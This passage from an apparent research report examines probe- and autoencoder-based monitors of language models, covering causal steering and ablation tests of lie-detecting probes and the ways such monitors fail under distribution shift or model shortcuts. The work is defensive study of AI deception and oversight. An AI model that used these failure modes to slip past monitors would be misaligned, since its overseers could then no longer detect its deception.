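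*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) looks at new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept A with B and B with C, while the test pairs A with C. In a toy example, even a sparse autoencoder trained with full supervision could not reconstruct the new pair. Linear probes also failed when there were more concepts than dimensions to store them in. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a known type of attack in a setting where it had never appeared.

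Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that earlier tests may undervalue sparse autoencoders because most used clean labels and little distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues did test noisy labels and eight shifts, but those are a small sample of the changes a monitor could face.

### What causal tests can certify

A developer can also ask whether the monitored model uses the direction that a probe reads. One test, called steering, adds the direction to the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Another removes it. If *v* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation *x* becomes

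*x* − (*x·v*)*v*

One test of a lie-detecting probe is to remove the direction it reads from the model's activations, so that the probe gets no signal from that direction. If the model keeps lying at the same rate, the probe may have been reading something that accompanies lies without causing them.

Marks and Tegmark steered Llama-2 models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the altered statement as confidently as an unaltered one of the opposite kind. Averaged over four training sets and both directions of change, logistic regression scored 0.24 and the difference in means scored 0.72 on the 13-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.79 and 0.83.

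Yet the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the statements used in this test. Mallen and colleagues also found that difference-in-means directions influenced the model's answers far more than logistic regression directions did, although the two probes transferred almost equally well. Probes can therefore differ greatly in causal effect even when they are almost equally good at detection.

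A direction can even steer a model well but be a poor detector. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe to separate likely from unlikely text, without using true and false statements. Its difference-in-means direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the smaller model, but probes trained this way classified true and false statements poorly. Conversely, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) warns that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that makes a model's text more truthful.

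A probe that fails a causal test can still work as a monitor. It may be detecting a by-product of deception, which reveals the deception as long as the two occur together. Failing the test is a reason to doubt that they will keep occurring together after a shift, but the test does not measure how often they will.

A monitor can pass a causal test and still be fragile, because the model itself can use a shortcut. Suppose a model lies more often when prompts are written like fiction. Removing a direction for fictional style would then reduce lying, so a monitor that reads this direction would pass the test, but it would miss lies in business emails. Causal tests therefore need to cover the settings in which the monitor will run.

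The interventions can also mislead. Adding too much of a direction may push activations to values that never occur naturally, and the model may respond in ways it otherwise would not. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk on Llama by copying activations from one real prompt to another. Removing a direction may leave the behaviour unchanged if later layers rebuild the missing information from other directions.

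The behaviour to test is less clear for misuse monitors. The label describes what the user wants, and the model may recognise a harmful request without refusing it. A direction that controls refusal could therefore pass a causal test and still miss the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the most important ones to catch.
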